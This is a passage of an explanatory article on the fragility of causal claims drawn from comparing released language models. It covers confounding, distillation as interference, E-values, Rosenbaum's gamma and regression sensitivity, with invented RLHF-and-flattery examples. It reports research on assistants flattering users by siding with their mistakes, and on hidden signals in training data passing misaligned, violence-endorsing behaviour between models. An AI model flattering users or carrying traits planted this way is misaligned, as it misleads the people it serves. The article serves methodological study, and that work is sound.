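# How fragile are causal claims drawn from comparing different released AI models

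## What a comparison of released models can show about cause

Researchers who want to know how a training choice affects the behaviour of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often compare models that companies and research groups have already released. They group the models by whether the developer made the choice, measure some behaviour in both groups, and attribute the difference to the choice. This is like concluding that coffee makes people live longer because coffee drinkers do. Nobody ran an experiment, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Epidemiologists judge such evidence with sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to be to explain the whole result.

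In an invented example, one company's assistant agrees with a user's mistaken statement in 40 of 100 test conversations, and a rival's does so in 20. Only the first company used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards answers people like. People like to hear that they are right, so RLHF could have doubled the rate of agreement, but this comparison alone does not show that it did.

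Other steps in building an assistant could also account for the gap. Developers begin with a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. All later training is called post-training. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes two usual steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate selected example answers. The second is preference learning, best known in the form of RLHF. In RLHF, annotators choose between pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. Some developers add further reinforcement learning at the end. The technical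 report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes this for a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI.

The two companies could have differed at any of these steps. The first may have started from a larger base model, or one trained on more recent text that included more forum posts. Its staff may have written the example answers in a warmer tone. It may have released its assistant a year later, when customers had come to expect friendliness, or given the assistant standing instructions to be encouraging. Any of these differences could raise the rate of agreement, and the figures would be 40 and 20 whichever one was responsible.

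### The effect of one change to one recipe

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give the question an exact form. They call everything a developer controls in making a model the training recipe: architecture, data, optimiser, random seeds and so on. A treatment is a change to that recipe, and an outcome is whatever the researcher measures afterwards. For a recipe ψ, a treatment a and an outcome y, the treatment effect is

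τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome of the unmodified recipe, and E is the expected value, or the average over many runs. The average is needed because the developer can't control all the randomness in training, so two runs of the same recipe can produce slightly different models.

In the invented case, let ψ be the first company's recipe without the RLHF stage, and let a be the addition of that stage. That company's released assistant gives one measurement of y(a). The other term in the subtraction requires the same company's assistant without RLHF, which does not exist. The comparison uses the rival's assistant instead, so the result depends on how good a substitute it is.

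Medicine has the same gap in its evidence, and it is permanent because nobody can observe one person both exposed and unexposed in the same circumstances, as Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. A developer, by contrast, can run a training recipe twice, and the main obstacle is cost. König and colleagues put the hardware for one frontier language model at tens of thousands of specialised chips, and at that scale developers can train a model only once. The ideal experiment would need many such runs, with and without the treatment. Even before today's largest models, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) called retraining on altered data "highly impractical" in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*.

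The cost of retraining also depends on which stage is changed. Changing the base model's data means retraining from scratch, but a developer who kept a copy of the model from just before RLHF can rerun that stage alone. Outsiders usually don't have that copy.

### Small experiments and ready-made models

One substitute for the ideal experiment is to run it on a smaller model, which König and colleagues call the proxy approach. A researcher might train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) instead of 90 billion, change only the treatment, and assume that the result carries over. Sometimes it does. The Chinese company DeepSeek predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. But such predictions have worked best for one quantity, the error a base model makes in predicting text, and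 several groups have found that the predictive formulas hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. Another group found that small runs no longer reliably identify the best data once other training settings change. Small models also can't be used to study a behaviour that appears only in large ones.

The other substitute requires almost no training. The researcher treats each released model as a row in a table, with what is known of its recipe in some columns and its measured behaviour in another, and looks for a relation between them. König and colleagues call this the observational approach. Its advantage is that it studies real, full-size models that other people have already paid to train. Its weakness is that the table is often incomplete. Developers of closed models often keep even the number of parameters secret, and developers who publish a model's weights, the numbers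 it learned in training, commonly don't disclose the data mix.

A few open model families allow a more controlled comparison because their developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, uses three such base models, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus. A researcher can measure flattery just before and after the preference stage (DPO) of OLMo 2, with the base model and the developer held constant. That removes most of the rival explanations in the invented case. But the comparison still covers only one run of one recipe, and it cannot separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data used with it, because both change during the stage.

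### When a gap between groups equals an effect

Whether a difference between two groups of released models can be interpreted as a treatment effect depends mainly on three conditions. Epidemiologists regularly debate these conditions, but König and colleagues found that earlier studies of released models had given them little attention.

**Exchangeability** requires that the treated and untreated models would have behaved alike, on average, under the same treatment. For example, it requires that if the developers who used RLHF had skipped it, their assistants would have flattered users as often as the assistants trained without it did. In symbols, the potential outcome Y(a) is independent of the treatment A that a model received. This condition fails when there is a confounder, which is a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome.

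König and colleagues single out calendar time as the confounder. Newer models need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score, and they have newer architectures, but training data also changed over the same years, partly because developers tuned it towards the tasks in the benchmarks. A researcher who compares old and new architectures could therefore credit the architectures with gains that came from the data.

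An invented table of twenty assistants shows how release date can make RLHF appear to increase flattery when it has no effect. Older assistants flatter at a rate of 20 percent and newer ones at 40 percent, with or without RLHF. Because RLHF is more common among the newer assistants, those trained with it have a higher average rate of flattery.

| | Without RLHF | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Older assistants | 8 models, 20% | 2 models, 20% |
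| Newer assistants | 2 models, 40% | 8 models, 40% |
| Average over the ten | 24% | 36% |

The bottom row shows a gap of 12 percentage points, but the gap within each row of dates is zero. Statisticians call comparing like with like in this way adjusting for a confounder. It works here because release dates are public, but it cannot work for a factor that nobody recorded.

Confounding can also reverse a result. Frauen and colleagues describe a service that sends its harder questions to its larger model. The larger model may then look worse than the smaller one in the service's logs because its questions were harder. A related failure arises because developers choose which models to release, and therefore which ones can enter the sample.

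**Positivity** requires that both versions of the treatment occur among otherwise similar models. If all ten newer assistants in the table had RLHF and none of the older ones did, the gap would grow to 20 points, and no calculation could divide it between the date and the training method, because there would be no newer assistant without RLHF to compare with. Igelström and colleagues distinguish impossible combinations from those missing by chance. Among released models, a third case seems likely, in which a combination is possible but no company sees a reason to sell it. Open developers sometimes build a missing combination on purpose. For example, one version of OLMo 3 received reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between.

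Adjusting for more factors makes exchangeability more believable but positivity harder to satisfy. Each added factor divides the models into smaller groups, and each group must still contain both treated and untreated models. With only a few dozen well-documented models, some groups soon lack one or the other.

**No interference** requires that treating one model does not affect the outcomes of the others. Vaccination is the standard example of a violation, since my neighbour's injection also protects me. The closest equivalent among language models is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

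Distillation is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate way for frontier labs to make cheaper versions of their own models. The announcement also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic is an interested party in that dispute, but Reuters also reported that Chinese developers use the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), is based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents.

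Suppose that the rival company in the invented case skipped RLHF but fine-tuned its assistant on answers that the first company's assistant had written. The rival's assistant would pick up some of the flattery from those answers. RLHF would then have indirectly affected both models, and the 20-point gap would understate what it does.

OLMo 3's preference data included 125,000 pairs in which Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 wrongly sided with users more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed. The study also trained separate versions on different parts of the preference data. The version trained only on the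 Qwen-written pairs sided with users more often than one trained only on pairs ranked by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At least part of the rise therefore came from the data, and so from Alibaba's choices about its Qwen models, although someone comparing OLMo 3 before and after DPO would attribute the rise to DPO.

Traits can even pass from one model to another through text unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love owls, had it write number sequences, and trained a student model on them. The student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 percent to more than 60 percent. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to write insecure code, which had made it misbehave more widely. Its students gave misaligned answers about 10 percent of the time, some of them calling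 for violence, although the researchers had filtered the data to leave only numbers.

This hidden route worked only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones, which matters for comparisons between companies. Numbers from a GPT model would probably not pass a love of owls to an unrelated competitor's model. The OLMo 3 result suggests that preference training is less restricted, since OLMo and Qwen have separate base models. A student can also learn flattery by ordinary imitation of flattering answers, whatever base model the teacher has.

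Statisticians usually add a fourth condition, consistency, which requires the treatment to be one definite thing. But "RLHF" can refer to different kinds of training. One company may pay specialists to check facts while another collects thumbs-up clicks from customers, and one method could increase flattery while the other reduces it. An estimate then averages over the different versions, as Igelström and colleagues note, and may not describe the effect at either company.

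### Differences that the treatment itself produces

Adjusting for every recorded variable would be a mistake, because some may be effects of the treatment rather than confounders. Suppose that RLHF makes answers longer, and that longer answers leave more room for compliments. Answer length is then a mediator, a step on the path from treatment to outcome. A researcher who compares only assistants with equally long answers removes part of the effect they set out to measure.

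This error can inflate an estimate, although many researchers expect it at worst to shrink one. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not always towards the null*, using simulated data on education and breast cancer. In their simulation, education raises the risk by several routes but also makes women less likely to smoke, which lowers it. The total effect is an increase of 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking blocks the protective route and raises the estimate to 13 points. If the protective route had been the stronger one, the same adjustment would have reversed the sign.

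The same could happen with assistants. RLHF might make a model more eager to please but also better informed, and better-informed models might correct users more often. If so, holding factual accuracy constant would overstate how much RLHF increases flattery overall.

When deciding whether to adjust for a factor, it helps to ask whether the treatment could have changed it. RLHF cannot change the size of the base model or the text it was trained on, so these are candidates for adjustment. The finished assistant's answer length, tone and benchmark scores all come after RLHF, so adjusting for them is suspect. Some factors are harder to classify. For example, a company that plans to use RLHF may write different fine-tuning examples because of that plan, and whether those examples count as part of the treatment depends on the researcher's question.

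### Four kinds of validity

Confounding is one of several ways a study of this kind can go wrong. König and colleagues sort these problems under four headings, using a scheme from the social sciences. The table shows how the headings apply to the two substitutes for the ideal experiment.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | Comparing released models | Controlled runs on small models |
|---|---|---|---|
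| Statistical | Is the estimate reliable, given the number of models behind it? | Often doubtful, since few models are well documented | Good, if the researcher trains enough of them |
| Internal | Does the estimate reflect cause and effect? | The main threat | Secured by the design |
| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | Doubtful when the effect varies between families | The main threat |
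| Construct | Do the treatment and outcome match the ones in the question? | Sound, unless substitutes fill in for missing records | Sound, unless a cheaper treatment or measure replaces the real one |

The construct row is the least intuitive. König and colleagues illustrate it with research on privacy, which asks how much a model reveals about the documents it was trained on. Experimenters often fine-tune a finished model on the documents several times, because that takes little compute. A base model is typically trained on a document once, early on, and retains little of it. The fine-tuning experiment measures a real effect, but of a different treatment, and it makes leaks look more likely than they are.

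The external row doesn't show a trade-off that anyone comparing released models faces. Pooling many families gives more data and a steadier estimate, but that estimate is an average over all their training recipes. If RLHF makes one family much more flattering and barely changes another, the average is a poor estimate for either. Estimating the effect separately for each family would need more models per family than most developers have released.

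Controlled runs and comparisons of released models have different weaknesses, so a claim supported by both is much stronger than a claim supported by only one. When they disagree, the comparison may still be right, because the effect may differ in full-size models.

Other sciences have spent decades developing methods for the internal row. König and colleagues report that this methodology "has found surprisingly little application" in research on released models, though they see substantial reason to believe exchangeability fails in practice. Frauen and colleagues also find causal methods underrepresented in the development of language models. One exception is a study by Elazar and colleagues, who used a diagram of assumed causes to estimate how far 32 language models answer factual questions with whatever word most often appears beside the subject in their training text. A model doing this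 might give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. They could adjust for confounders because they could count words in the training text.

Researchers who compare commercial assistants have no such text to count, so they cannot measure the confounder, as adjustment requires. König and colleagues suspect that this lack of records is part of the reason for the neglect. The data on released models also cannot show whether exchangeability holds. Sensitivity analysis, which Frauen and colleagues list among the tools for quantifying bias, does not require measuring the confounder. It calculates how strong the confounder would have to be to explain the observed difference.

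## How strong a hidden difference must be to explain a gap in rates

In 1958 Hammond and Horn reported 397 cases of lung cancer among 78,954 American smokers and 51 among 108,829 non-smokers, so the disease was more than ten times as common among smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might explain the whole difference by making people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer. Researchers could not settle the question with an experiment, because they could not assign people to smoke.

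In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues worked out how strong a hidden factor, such as a gene, would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, retell the argument with round numbers. If smokers get lung cancer nine times as often as non-smokers, and smoking itself is harmless, then whatever causes the cancer must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor, so Cornfield's group concluded that confounding alone could not explain the association. Ding, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation*, call this the first formal sensitivity analysis.

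To see why, suppose the gene causes every case of lung cancer and is three times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Lung cancer will then also be three times as common among smokers. If people without the gene sometimes get the disease too, the ratio will be below three. The gene therefore can't make the ratio of cancer rates between the two groups larger than the ratio of gene frequencies.

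### The largest gap a hidden factor can produce

The risk ratio is the rate of a behaviour in one group divided by its rate in another. For Hammond and Horn's smokers it was 10.73. In an invented comparison of many released assistants, those trained with RLHF side with a mistaken user in 20 percent of test conversations, and the others do so in 10 percent. The risk ratio is therefore 2.

Suppose that RLHF has no effect on this behaviour. The real cause is the tone of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, which some developers wrote warmly and others plainly, and nobody recorded which. Two numbers describe how strong this hidden factor is:

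- *a* is the share of RLHF assistants that had warm examples, divided by the share among the other assistants.
- *b* is the rate of flattery among assistants with warm examples, divided by the rate among those with plain ones.

Let *f* be the share of RLHF assistants with warm examples, so that the share among the others is *f*/*a*, and let *r* be the rate of flattery with plain examples. Then

rate with RLHF = r(1 + (b − 1)f)

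rate without RLHF = r(1 + (b − 1)f/a)

Dividing the first line by the second removes *r*. If *a* and *b* are both above 1, the result rises with *f*, so it is largest when *f* = 1 and every RLHF assistant had warm examples. That gives

B = b / (1 + (b − 1)/a) = ab / (a + b − 1)

B is the largest risk ratio that the hidden factor could produce on its own. If warm examples are three times as common among the RLHF assistants and triple the rate of flattery, B is 9/5, or 1.8, which is too low to explain a ratio of 2. If they are four times as common and still triple the rate, B is 12/6, or 2, which is just enough. In that case, all the RLHF assistants had warm examples and flatter at 20 percent. A quarter of the other assistants also had them and flatter at 20 percent, while the rest flatter at 6.7 percent, so the average for the others is 10 percent.

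This short proof follows Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) and covers a factor that is either present or absent. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015) proves the same bound for hidden factors of any kind, including factors with many levels and several factors acting together. In the general version, *a* is the largest ratio for any level of the factor, and *b* compares the levels with the highest and lowest rates of the outcome. Earlier methods often had to assume a single yes-or-no confounder, or one whose effect was the same with and without the treatment.

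The bound is also useful when the treatment does have an effect. Dividing the observed ratio by B gives the lowest value the true ratio could have. A hidden factor with *a* and *b* both equal to 2 has a B of 1.33, so it could reduce the invented ratio of 2 to no lower than 1.5.

### The E-value

Researchers usually want one number instead of two. If *a* and *b* both equal *w*, then B is w²/(2w − 1). Setting this equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives the quadratic w² − 2RR·w + RR = 0, and its larger root is

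E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

VanderWeele and Ding named this quantity the E-value in 2017, with the E standing for "evidence". For the invented assistants it is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden factor equally associated with RLHF and flattery would need a risk ratio of at least 3.41 with each to explain the gap completely. For Hammond and Horn's smokers the E-value is 20.95.

A weaker link on one side requires a stronger link on the other. These pairs are each just strong enough to explain a risk ratio of 2:

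| Ratio with the treatment (*a*) | Ratio with the outcome (*b*) |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 2.22 |
| unlimited | 2 |

Both ratios must be at least 2, which is Cornfield's condition, and at least one must reach the E-value of 3.41. A factor that meets both requirements may still be too weak, so it is safer to calculate B. In an example from Ding and VanderWeele, the observed ratio is 3 and the E-value is 5.45. A confounder with ratios of 5.5 and 3.1 meets both requirements, but its B is 2.24, which is too small to explain the observed ratio.

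The newer bound makes Fisher's gene even less believable than Cornfield's argument did. A gene with a risk ratio of 10.73 for both smoking and cancer would just meet Cornfield's condition, but its B is 5.63, so smokers would still have at least 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers after accounting for the gene.

### The same gap under another name

The E-value changes if the researcher instead counts the conversations in which the assistant did *not* flatter, which make up 80 percent of the total with RLHF and 90 percent without. The ratio is now below 1, and the usual rule, given in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, is to invert it first. The inverted ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and the E-value falls from 3.41 to 1.5.

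Both figures are correct, because they describe the same hidden factor on different scales. Suppose that a third of the RLHF assistants had warm examples and none of the others did, and that the rate of flattery is 40 percent with warm examples and 10 percent with plain ones. The RLHF assistants then average 20 percent and the others 10 percent, so this factor explains the whole gap. The factor looks enormous when measured by flattery, since warm examples quadruple the rate and are infinitely more common in the RLHF group. It looks modest when measured by the absence of flattery, since assistants with plain examples avoid flattery 1.5 times as often (90 percent against 60) and are 1.5 times as common among the assistants without RLHF (100 percent against 67).

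The E-value for a gap between AI models depends on whether the results are expressed as accuracy or error, and researchers report some results each way. Scores of 90 and 80 percent on a test give an E-value of 1.5, while the matching error rates of 10 and 20 percent give 3.41. In medicine, the outcome is usually a rare disease, and hardly anyone would calculate the ratio of people who stayed healthy. For a benchmark, neither accuracy nor error is the natural choice, so a researcher who reports only the larger E-value makes the result look sturdier than it may be.

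Using differences instead of ratios avoids this problem. If a hidden factor is either present or absent and the treatment has no effect, the gap in the outcome equals the gap in the factor multiplied by the factor's effect. In the last example, a 33-point gap in the factor and a 30-point effect produce the observed 10-point gap (0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10), however the researcher names the outcome. Either the factor's gap or its effect must therefore be at least √0.10, or about 32 points. This requirement gets weaker as the hidden factor gains more levels, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives this as the reason Ding and VanderWeele concentrated on ratios.

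### More prompts do not mean more models

The E-value of 3.41 is calculated as if the observed rates were exact, although they come from a limited number of conversations. To account for this uncertainty, researchers usually calculate a second E-value for the end of the 95 percent confidence interval closer to a risk ratio of 1. If the interval includes 1, that E-value is 1, because the data are compatible with no association even without confounding.

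VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, compare two imaginary studies that both find a ratio of 1.18. The first has a lower confidence limit of 1.04, which has an E-value of 1.24. The second has a lower confidence limit of 1.12, which has an E-value of 1.49. Risk ratios of 1.24 are common in medical research and ratios of 1.5 are rarer, though most readers would treat the two studies as much the same.

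For the invented assistants, the second E-value depends heavily on the number of test conversations:

| Conversations in each group | 95% interval for the risk ratio | E-value for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 to 4.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.60 to 2.50 | 2.58 |
| 10,000 | 1.86 to 2.15 | 3.13 |

Prompts are cheap, so anyone with a modest budget can run enough of them to reach the bottom row. But the interval there is misleading, because it is calculated as if each conversation were a separate piece of evidence about RLHF. Ten thousand conversations with one assistant can show how often that assistant flatters, but not how often another assistant with RLHF would.

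Suppose each group contains five assistants, and the true rates within a group have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. With 100 prompts per assistant, the standard error of the RLHF group's average is 4.0 points. Using 10,000 prompts per assistant lowers the standard error only to 3.6 points, because the spread between assistants remains. Testing ten assistants with 100 prompts each would lower it to 2.8 points, using a fiftieth as many prompts in total.

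Comparing more models would not remove hidden confounding. If every developer that uses RLHF also writes warm examples, a thousand such assistants would show the same misleading gap as ten, with a narrower confidence interval. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes the same point about large observational studies, where slight confounding can produce tiny p-values even when there is no effect.

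### Objections to the E-value

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, objected that the E-value contains nothing new because it is an almost linear transformation of the risk ratio, close to twice the ratio when the ratio is large. They also argued that it may rest on unrealistic assumptions, and that there can be no general rule for when an E-value is small enough to worry about.

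VanderWeele and colleagues agree that the first point is mathematically correct, but argue that the E-value's scale helps readers, because few people can look at a lower limit of 1.12 and see that a confounder with ratios of about 1.5 would bring it down to 1. They compare the E-value to the p-value, which researchers can often derive from the confidence interval but find useful anyway.

They also agree that there can be no fixed cut-off. An E-value of 2 may be reassuring in a study of deaths from all causes, where few factors double the risk, but not in a study of suicide, where several known factors raise the risk five- or tenfold. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) recommends comparing the E-value with the associations of measured factors. For AI assistants, release date could be one such factor. If newer assistants flatter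 twice as often as older ones, it is plausible that a hidden factor also doubles the rate. This comparison is only a rough guide, since factors that developers keep secret may be stronger than the ones they disclose.

Researchers seem to read their own E-values generously. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers that presented 516 E-values, and only 14 of the papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main results. VanderWeele and Mathur concede that there was misuse, and note that 33 of the 87 gave no E-value for the confidence limit. But they also point out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers, which came from the same journals and used no E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all. A crude calculation still seems better than not discussing confounding, provided that readers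 don't treat it as proof that a result is sound.

A more technical objection, from Zhang and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019) in *A Semiparametric Approach to Model-based Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Studies*, is that *a* depends on how common the hidden factor is, as well as on how strongly it influences treatment. Suppose that 80 percent of developers who write warm examples adopt RLHF, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If one developer in ten writes warm examples, *a* is 5.1. If nine in ten do, it is 1.3, although warmth has the same influence on the choice of RLHF. Someone who knows a lot about how developers make decisions may therefore still be unable to judge whether 3.41 is plausible.

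How much of a gap a hidden factor can explain also depends on how common the factor is. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every treated model has it. If only a tenth of the RLHF assistants had warm examples, a factor with *a* and *b* both at 3.41 would produce a risk ratio of 1.16. The E-value is then far too pessimistic, as VanderWeele and colleagues acknowledge for rare confounders.

An E-value also doesn't measure how likely it is that a strong enough confounder exists. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating this probability by combining the threshold with probabilities for different strengths of confounding. The result will depend on those probabilities, which for released models would have to come from evidence on how much models differ for reasons nobody recorded.

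### A hidden factor that coincides with the treatment

Cornfield's argument persuaded people partly because it is hard to imagine a gene that nearly every smoker carries and hardly any non-smoker does. Among released models, hidden differences that lopsided are common. If only one developer uses a training method, everything else unique to that developer, such as its style guide, annotators and private data, is present in every model trained with the method and absent from all the others.

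The share of untreated models with the hidden factor is then zero, and *a* has no upper limit. As *a* grows, the *b* − 1 in the denominator of ab/(a + b − 1) matters less, and B approaches *b*. A habit of that one developer that doubles the rate of flattery can therefore fully explain a risk ratio of 2. The E-value of 3.41 is still a correct minimum for the larger of the two ratios, but it is not reassuring here, because the ratio with the treatment always exceeds it. The risk ratio is the better guide in such comparisons, since it equals the smallest effect that the developer's other habits would need in order to explain the gap.

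Those habits can also act together. The bound covers any number of hidden factors, but *b* then compares the most flattering combination with the least flattering one, so large values of *b* become easier to believe. VanderWeele and colleagues give the example of deaths from all causes. One unmeasured factor seems unlikely to produce a fivefold difference in risk, but a difference that large is quite plausible between someone young, rich and healthy in a safe country and someone old, poor and frail in a country at war. VanderWeele and Mathur conclude that if three or four important known confounders are unmeasured, a study probably can't give a reasonable estimate, and even a large E-value would be weak evidence.

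Comparisons between companies are often in that position, because outsiders can't see most of the ways in which rival assistants differ. A small E-value is still worth reporting, because it shows that a modest hidden difference could be enough to explain the gap. A large E-value shouldn't persuade readers unless the researcher has already accounted for the obvious differences.

One developer's hidden habit must be stronger to explain the gap when the treated assistants come from several developers. Suppose that *n* developers used RLHF and supplied equal numbers of assistants, and that only one of them has the habit. To explain the whole gap, the habit must multiply that developer's rate by 1 + n(RR − 1). For a risk ratio (RR) of 2, this multiplier is 2 with one developer, 3 with two and 6 with five. With five, four developers' assistants would flatter at 10 percent and the fifth's at 60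 percent, a difference that would be obvious from the separate rates. This advantage disappears if the developers share the habit, for example because they all tuned their assistants to please the same customers.

### Matched pairs and Rosenbaum's gamma

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced another approach in 1987, for studies that match each treated subject with a similar untreated one. A researcher could pair each RLHF assistant with one of about the same size and age that had no RLHF, then use a sign test, which counts the pairs in which the RLHF assistant flatters more. If RLHF has no effect, and chance alone decided which member of each pair received it, the RLHF assistant has a one-in-two chance of being the more flattering. The probability that it flatters more in all five of five pairs is then 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold. With only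 four pairs, the lowest possible probability is 1 in 16, which is above the threshold.

Hidden differences may have made one member of a pair more likely than the other to receive the treatment. Rosenbaum measured this with odds, the probability of receiving the treatment divided by the probability of not receiving it. His gamma (Γ) is the largest factor by which the odds may differ between two members of a pair. If their odds are o₁ and o₂, and exactly one of them received the treatment, the probability that it was the first is o₁/(o₁ + o₂), which is at most Γ/(1 + Γ).

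In the worst case, the hidden difference always favours the assistant that would have flattered more anyway. The probability that *n* pairs all point the same way is then (Γ/(1 + Γ))ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

Γ = q / (1 − q), where q = 0.05^(1/n)

The table gives the largest Γ at which the result is still significant at the one-sided 5 percent level. For five pairs, this Γ is 1.22 and q is 0.549.

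| Pairs | Γ if every pair agrees | Γ if one pair disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.22 | not significant even at Γ = 1 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 6.19 | 3.63 |

A result from five unanimous pairs is fragile, because a hidden difference that raised one assistant's chance of being the treated member of its pair from 50 to 55 percent would undo it. With ten unanimous pairs the chance would have to reach 74 percent, and with twenty, 86 percent. Extra prompts can make the direction of a pair's difference more certain, but each pair still contributes only one sign.

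A small p-value does not guarantee that a result will stay significant at a large Γ. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies the method to matched data from a well-known study of job training, with a test that also uses the size of each difference. The p-value is 0.002 if there is no hidden bias, but the result stops being significant once Γ passes about 1.23.

Γ limits only the hidden factor's link with the treatment, and the calculation assumes the worst case for its link with the outcome. If the factor coincides with the treatment, as when a developer's habits fully determine which models receive RLHF, Γ is infinite and no number of pairs can rule out that factor as the explanation for the gap.

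Multiplying the probabilities also requires the pairs to be independent, which is hard to satisfy when one company makes many models. Suppose a company applied RLHF to all ten sizes of its assistant and a rival applied it to none of its ten. Matching them by size produces ten pairs, and if all ten differ in the same direction, the table gives a gamma of 2.86. But each company made its choice only once, so the ten pairs provide little more evidence than a single pair would.

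## How strong a hidden difference must be to overturn a regression across many models

The E-value and Rosenbaum's gamma suit a comparison of two groups. Researchers who want to adjust for several measured factors at once usually fit a regression in which each row of data is one released model. An invented table has 54 assistants, half of them trained with RLHF. For each, it records the rate of flattery, the release date and log compute, which is the logarithm of the computing power used to train the base model. The regression is

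flattery = constant + τ·RLHF + β₁·log compute + β₂·date + error

RLHF is 1 for assistants that had it and 0 for the rest. The software chooses the four coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. If the relationships are roughly linear, τ is the average gap between assistants with and without RLHF that are alike in compute and date.

Suppose the RLHF assistants flatter 10 percentage points more often before any adjustment, and the gap falls to 6 points after the regression adjusts for compute and date. The standard error is 2 points, so the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 3. The regression has 50 degrees of freedom (54 rows minus four coefficients). The result is clearly significant by the usual standards, but it could still be due to a variable missing from the table.

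### Impact times imbalance

Statisticians call the resulting error omitted variable bias. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, describe it as the missing factor's "impact times its imbalance". The impact is how much the outcome differs with the factor among models with the same treatment, compute and date. The imbalance is how much more of the factor treated models have than untreated models of the same compute and date.

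The missing factor could again be warm example answers in fine-tuning. Suppose these raise the rate of flattery by 10 points, and 80 percent of the RLHF assistants were trained on them but only 20 percent of comparable assistants without RLHF were. The bias is then 10 × (0.80 − 0.20), or 6 points, which is the whole estimate.

This is easy to follow when the factor is either present or absent. If warmth comes in degrees, nobody knows what one unit of it is, and doubling the scale would halve the impact and double the imbalance. It is also unclear how to treat several missing factors together. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore measure the hidden factor's strength by its partial R², the share of the variation left over after adjustment that one further variable explains. Two of these shares are needed:

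- R²(treatment) is the share of the variation in RLHF use that the hidden factor explains, after accounting for compute and date.
- R²(outcome) is the share of the variation in flattery that it explains, after accounting for compute, date and RLHF.

The size of the bias is then

bias = standard error × √( df · R²(outcome) · R²(treatment) / (1 − R²(treatment)) )

where df is the degrees of freedom. In the invented table, the warm examples explain 24 percent of the leftover variation in RLHF use and 57 percent of the leftover variation in flattery. The formula gives 2 × √(50 × 0.57 × 0.24/0.76), which is again 6 points.

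The bias given by the formula doesn't depend on the number of models. Adding models shrinks the standard error and raises the degrees of freedom, and the two changes cancel because the standard error times √df equals the leftover spread of the outcome divided by the leftover spread of the treatment.

The formula is exact for a single hidden factor. For several factors acting together, including ones with nonlinear effects, it gives the largest bias they could cause if they jointly explained those shares. Unlike the E-value, it doesn't depend on whether a researcher counts flattering answers or honest ones, because subtracting every rate from 100 leaves both shares unchanged.

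The two shares don't count equally. R²(outcome) can't exceed 1, but R²(treatment)/(1 − R²(treatment)) grows without limit as the hidden factor comes closer to coinciding with the treatment. Each of these pairs would reduce the invented estimate of 6 points to zero:

| Share of leftover variation in RLHF use | Share of leftover variation in flattery |
|---|---|
| 15% | 100% |
| 24% | 57% |
| 34% | 34% |
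| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the hidden factor almost coincides with RLHF use, as can happen when the factor is one developer's habits. Even a very small effect of that factor on flattery would then be enough to produce the whole estimate.

### The robustness value

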